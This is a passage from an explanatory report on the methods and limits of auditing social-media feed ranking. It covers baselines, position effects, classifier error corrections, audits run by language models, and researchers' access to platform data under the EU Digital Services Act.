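| User panel | What volunteers saw or watched | How common exposure is among similar people | High | Volunteers are unusual, and phone use is missing |
| Paired feeds | One person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment | How the two feeds differ | Medium to high | The baseline is not neutral |
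| Reranking experiment | What volunteers do after an extension reorders their feeds | The effect of that reordering on them | High | Short, and usually limited to desktop browsers |
| Platform's internal experiment | Scores, moderation signals, exposure and behaviour | The effect of a change in ranking or demotion | Low for the platform, impossible for others | The company chooses the duration and what to publish |
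| Natural experiment | Exposure before and after a change or fault | The change had an effect, if nothing else happened at the same time | Low if the data exist | Something else did happen |
| Simulation from published code | Scores under different formulas | What a formula does under the model's assumptions | Low | Missing weights and unrealistic users |

The available evidence depends a lot on how much time and money each method takes. Futurism's reporter needed about an hour and a new Instagram account, while Gauthier and colleagues had to pay almost 5,000 X users to stay on one feed for seven weeks. The expensive designs can also mislead. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it can't correct a misleading baseline, a ranking that changes halfway through or a classifier that mislabels posts.

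### Baselines and changes during a study

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and this bias can reverse an audit's result. Suppose someone follows nine friends who each post once a day and one unreliable news site that posts 30 times a day. The site supplies 30 of the 39 posts in the chronological feed, or 77%. If the ranked feed gives the site 40% of the space, its share is 0.52 times its chronological share, and an auditor would report that ranking roughly halves the site's exposure. If another auditor used a baseline that gives every followed account equal space, the site's baseline share would be 10%, and the same ranked feed would appear to quadruple its exposure.

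Neither baseline is the correct one. An advantage of the chronological feed is that some platforms offer it, so users can learn from the comparison what would happen if they switched. Reporting both ratios would show how much the result depends on posting frequency.

The ranking can also change during a study, as it did when Facebook introduced its emergency measures in the middle of the 2020 feed experiment. The academics had preregistered that experiment, declaring its design in advance. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and that a company could temporarily improve its ranking if it knew researchers were watching. Facebook had an obvious other motive in 2020, but an unannounced change causes the same problem whatever the motive. If Mick reads X's code correctly, X changed its weights between August and December 2026, so an audit that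 ran through the autumn would have mixed results from at least two formulas.

Auditors can partly protect themselves by collecting both feeds throughout the study and reporting the results week by week. A change to the ranking should then show up as a jump in the gap between the feeds, whereas a big news event should affect both.

### Who takes part

Desktop browser extensions can't record phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling. People who let researchers record their browsing may also differ from those who refuse. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, said in a keynote that what researchers know about platforms tends to come from a highly active and visible subset of users (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

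Small panels are especially unreliable for measuring exposure to rare content. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube panel, about seven people accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. If three of them had declined to install the extension, the panel's total time on those channels might have been a third lower. The data would probably still have shown that a few people do most of the viewing, but the exact percentages depend heavily on who volunteered.

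### The effect of position

People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, whatever those posts contain. *The Ranking Effect* reports a 2025 experiment in which 585 American Reddit users looked at screenshots of the site's page of popular posts. Each participant saw three sets of ten posts and had two minutes per set to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated each set so that different participants saw the same post in different positions, mostly next to the same posts.

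Participants chose the top post about 36% of the time and a post in the bottom half about 23% of the time. After adjusting for participants' interests and other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower in positions six to ten than at the top. Only 27 people (4.6%) named position as a reason for their choices. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants considered a post.

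An audit that reports the harmful share of the first ten posts gives all ten positions equal weight. If a demotion moves the only harmful post from first to eighth, the share is still one in ten and the audit shows no effect, although in this experiment the post in eighth place drew 37% fewer selections than the top post. Auditors can avoid this by weighting higher positions more heavily, as Ye and colleagues did on X.

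Position also distorts engagement counts, because a post at the top gets some of its clicks from being there. A ranking trained on those clicks may count them as interest and keep the post at the top. The experiment probably understates the effect on a real feed, since participants were shown all ten posts and had to choose at least one, while a real user may leave before reaching the eighth.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

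Auditors who collect thousands of posts usually need a classifier to identify the harmful ones. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful posts it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless posts it does not flag. Suppose 5% of the ranked feed and 3% of the baseline are truly harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| Per 1,000 posts | Ranked feed | Baseline |
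|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 30 |
| Harmful posts that the classifier catches | 40 | 24 |
| Harmless posts that it counts by mistake | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Total that the auditor reports | 87.5 (8.75%) | 72.5 (7.25%) |

The true ratio is 5 / 3 = 1.67, but the auditor reports 8.75 / 7.25 = 1.21. Most of the posts the classifier counts are harmless, and they add almost the same amount to each feed's count, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The difference between the feeds is distorted less, falling from 2 percentage points to 1.5.

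If the auditor knows both accuracy figures, a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests recovers the true share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the ranked feed, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. For the baseline, it gives 0.0225 / 0.75, or 3%.

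When harmful posts are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, the corrected ratio becomes 2.2. At 96%, it becomes 1.46. An estimate based on 200 harmless posts has a margin of error of about three percentage points. At 92%, the low end of that range, the formula returns a negative share of harmful posts for the baseline, because a classifier with that specificity should have produced more false alarms than the total number of posts it flagged.

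The formula also goes wrong if the classifier makes more mistakes on one feed than on the other. Suppose 3% of the posts in each feed are harmful, but the ranked feed contains more heated political posts, which lower the classifier's specificity there to 93%. The auditor would then report that 9.19% of posts in the ranked feed are harmful, against 7.25% in the other, an apparent amplification of 1.27 where none exists. Auditors can correct this by having people label a random sample from each feed and calculating the error rates separately.

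### Ratings of publishers

An audit that rates publishers instead of individual posts uses the publisher's rating as a rough proxy for whether a post is false. Suppose that 20% of posts from low-credibility sources contain a false claim, compared with 2% of all other posts. If those sources supply 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the baseline, the ratio for sources is 1.5. But false posts make up 4.16% of the ranked feed and 3.44% of the baseline, a ratio of only 1.21. The ratio for false posts could also exceed 1.5 if the ranking favoured low-credibility sources' false posts over their accurate ones, and an audit that rates only publishers can't detect this.

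Studies are also hard to compare when they define untrustworthy content differently. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the 2020 experiment counted any post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, while their reanalysis used ratings of news sites. The 40.9% and 24% reductions discussed earlier therefore apply to different sets of content.

### Audits run by language models

Language models have made classification much cheaper, and some auditors, including Morosini and colleagues on X and Pecher and colleagues on TikTok, now also let a model control the test account. The TikTok team compared five models on 350 videos they found with simple searches and labelled by hand: 50 for each of the four polarising topics, 50 about cooking and 100 on other subjects. Because they used the same videos to choose the model and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is probably somewhat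 too high. They also tested accuracy on stance with only 50 videos per topic.

All the model's errors about topics were false positives, which matter most where real examples are scarce. On vaccines, it misclassified 5% of the test videos. The audit's 68 accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos, an average of at least 1,176 per account. If the eight accounts interested only in vaccines were typical, they encountered about 9,400 videos. A false-positive rate of 5% would have produced some 470 supposed vaccine videos, but the audit found 126. The model must therefore have had a lower error rate in those feeds than on the test, perhaps because most recommended videos had nothing to do with health. But a rate of just over 1% could produce all 126 by mistake, so somebody would have to check those videos before drawing conclusions from them.

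In an ordinary audit, a classification error affects only the count. When a model controls the account, the error also makes the account like and bookmark the wrong video, and TikTok adjusts its later recommendations to match.

Errors of this size don't make such audits unsound, because they are far too small to explain the contrast between thousands of political videos and a handful about climate change. TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts, and a model can follow a consistent persona for weeks at a cost low enough for auditors to test many topics at once. Small differences between groups are less reliable unless people have checked a random sample of the model's decisions.

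### What a strict test of an override needs

To show that a post kept its reach despite a moderation signal, an auditor needs three things for that post: the signal and when the platform applied it, the ranking score with and without the demotion, and the number of people who saw the post afterwards. Paired feeds provide only a sample of the exposure. Studies of Community Notes can use a visible signal and public view counts, but they lack ranking scores. X's published code includes the ranking formula but not the scores or labels of particular posts. Facebook's staff had all three when they tested the "bad for the world" classifier, but for most of the results, the public knows only the direction.

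With all three, an auditor could take 1,000 flagged posts, rebuild the feeds they were candidates for, both with and without the demotion, and count how many stayed near the top. If 40 stayed there because predicted engagement outweighed the demotion, the override rate would be 4%. If another 100 stayed there because the software never applied the demotion, the platform would have a fault to fix.

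Today only platforms, and regulators with the power to inspect them, can get this information. EU law does allow researchers to ask for most of it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the data-access procedure under the DSA, gives examples of what they may request:

| What the auditor needs to know | Matching data in the regulation's examples |
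|---|---|
| Whether the platform had flagged the post | Archives documenting moderated content |
| Who saw it | Each user's exposure to content |
| Why it ranked where it did | Data related to content recommendations |
| Whether the company had weakened a demotion | Results of A/B tests, and changelogs of moderation systems |

The examples don't name ranking scores, but scores seem to count as data about recommendations. A platform can't automatically refuse access on commercial grounds, though those grounds may justify stricter conditions. *Seeing in the dark* argues for a broad reading of the rules because researchers need data about how a whole platform operates, not just about individual users' activity.

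### Access to data in late 2026

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes the DSA gives researchers to platform data. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts. For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator, which checks the project against seven conditions and then requests the data for them. The Irish regulator makes the final decision in most cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

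Public data have become easier to get from some companies. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34% of applications for access in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. X rejects about three-quarters of applications, according to a tracker that relies on researchers' own reports (Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). In the tracker's data, X took an average of 69 days to decide, TikTok 32 and YouTube 13, but these averages are based on only 17, 13 and 3 applications respectively.

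Some applicants have gone to court, but an election can pass before a case is resolved. In April 2024, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a research and advocacy group, asked X for data to study Germany's coming election. X refused that November, DRI sued in February 2025, and a court later ruled that X should have granted access. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that DRI then had to sue again over data on Hungary's election. A Berlin court ruled that it should have sued in Ireland, and DRI won only on appeal.

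Successful applicants may still receive incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that existing studies indicate the platforms' research interfaces return less than ordinary users can see. The companies decide which formats, account types and historical records to include. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found against both Meta and TikTok on access to public data, DW reported.

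A strict test of an override depends on the non-public data, and access to that data has been much slower. Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns wrote in his notes on Weller's keynote that regulators still had not approved any applications.

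Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how they were refused data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve lawyers and data-protection staff from the start.

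Funding is another obstacle. Klinger and colleagues warn that researchers must secure money before they can request data, while funders want evidence that the data will be available. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the same problem, with independent and early-career researchers likely to be hurt most. The regulation is a little more flexible, since applicants may list funding that is still under evaluation.

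The DSA also covers only risks within the EU. Researchers from elsewhere may apply, but Klinger and colleagues note that it won't help anyone study an American election campaign, which is where much of the best evidence on Facebook and X comes from.

### Scraping

Scraping means using software to collect what a website displays. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. These losses made scraping more attractive, but it also carries legal risks. X's terms of service prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping its public data, and the European Commission objected to this in preliminary findings quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. European privacy law also applies, because a politician's public post can still contain personal data about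 the politician and other people.

Technical barriers matter just as much for audits of ranking. Each user's feed is different, so a scraper needs logged-in accounts that can evade the platform's bot detection, and it collects only what the platform shows those accounts. Klinger and colleagues recommend using scraped data mainly to check the data that platforms officially supply. Such comparisons have already helped expose gaps in the research interfaces. They are much less useful for finding overrides, because platforms don't normally send a post's ranking score or demotion to the user's browser.
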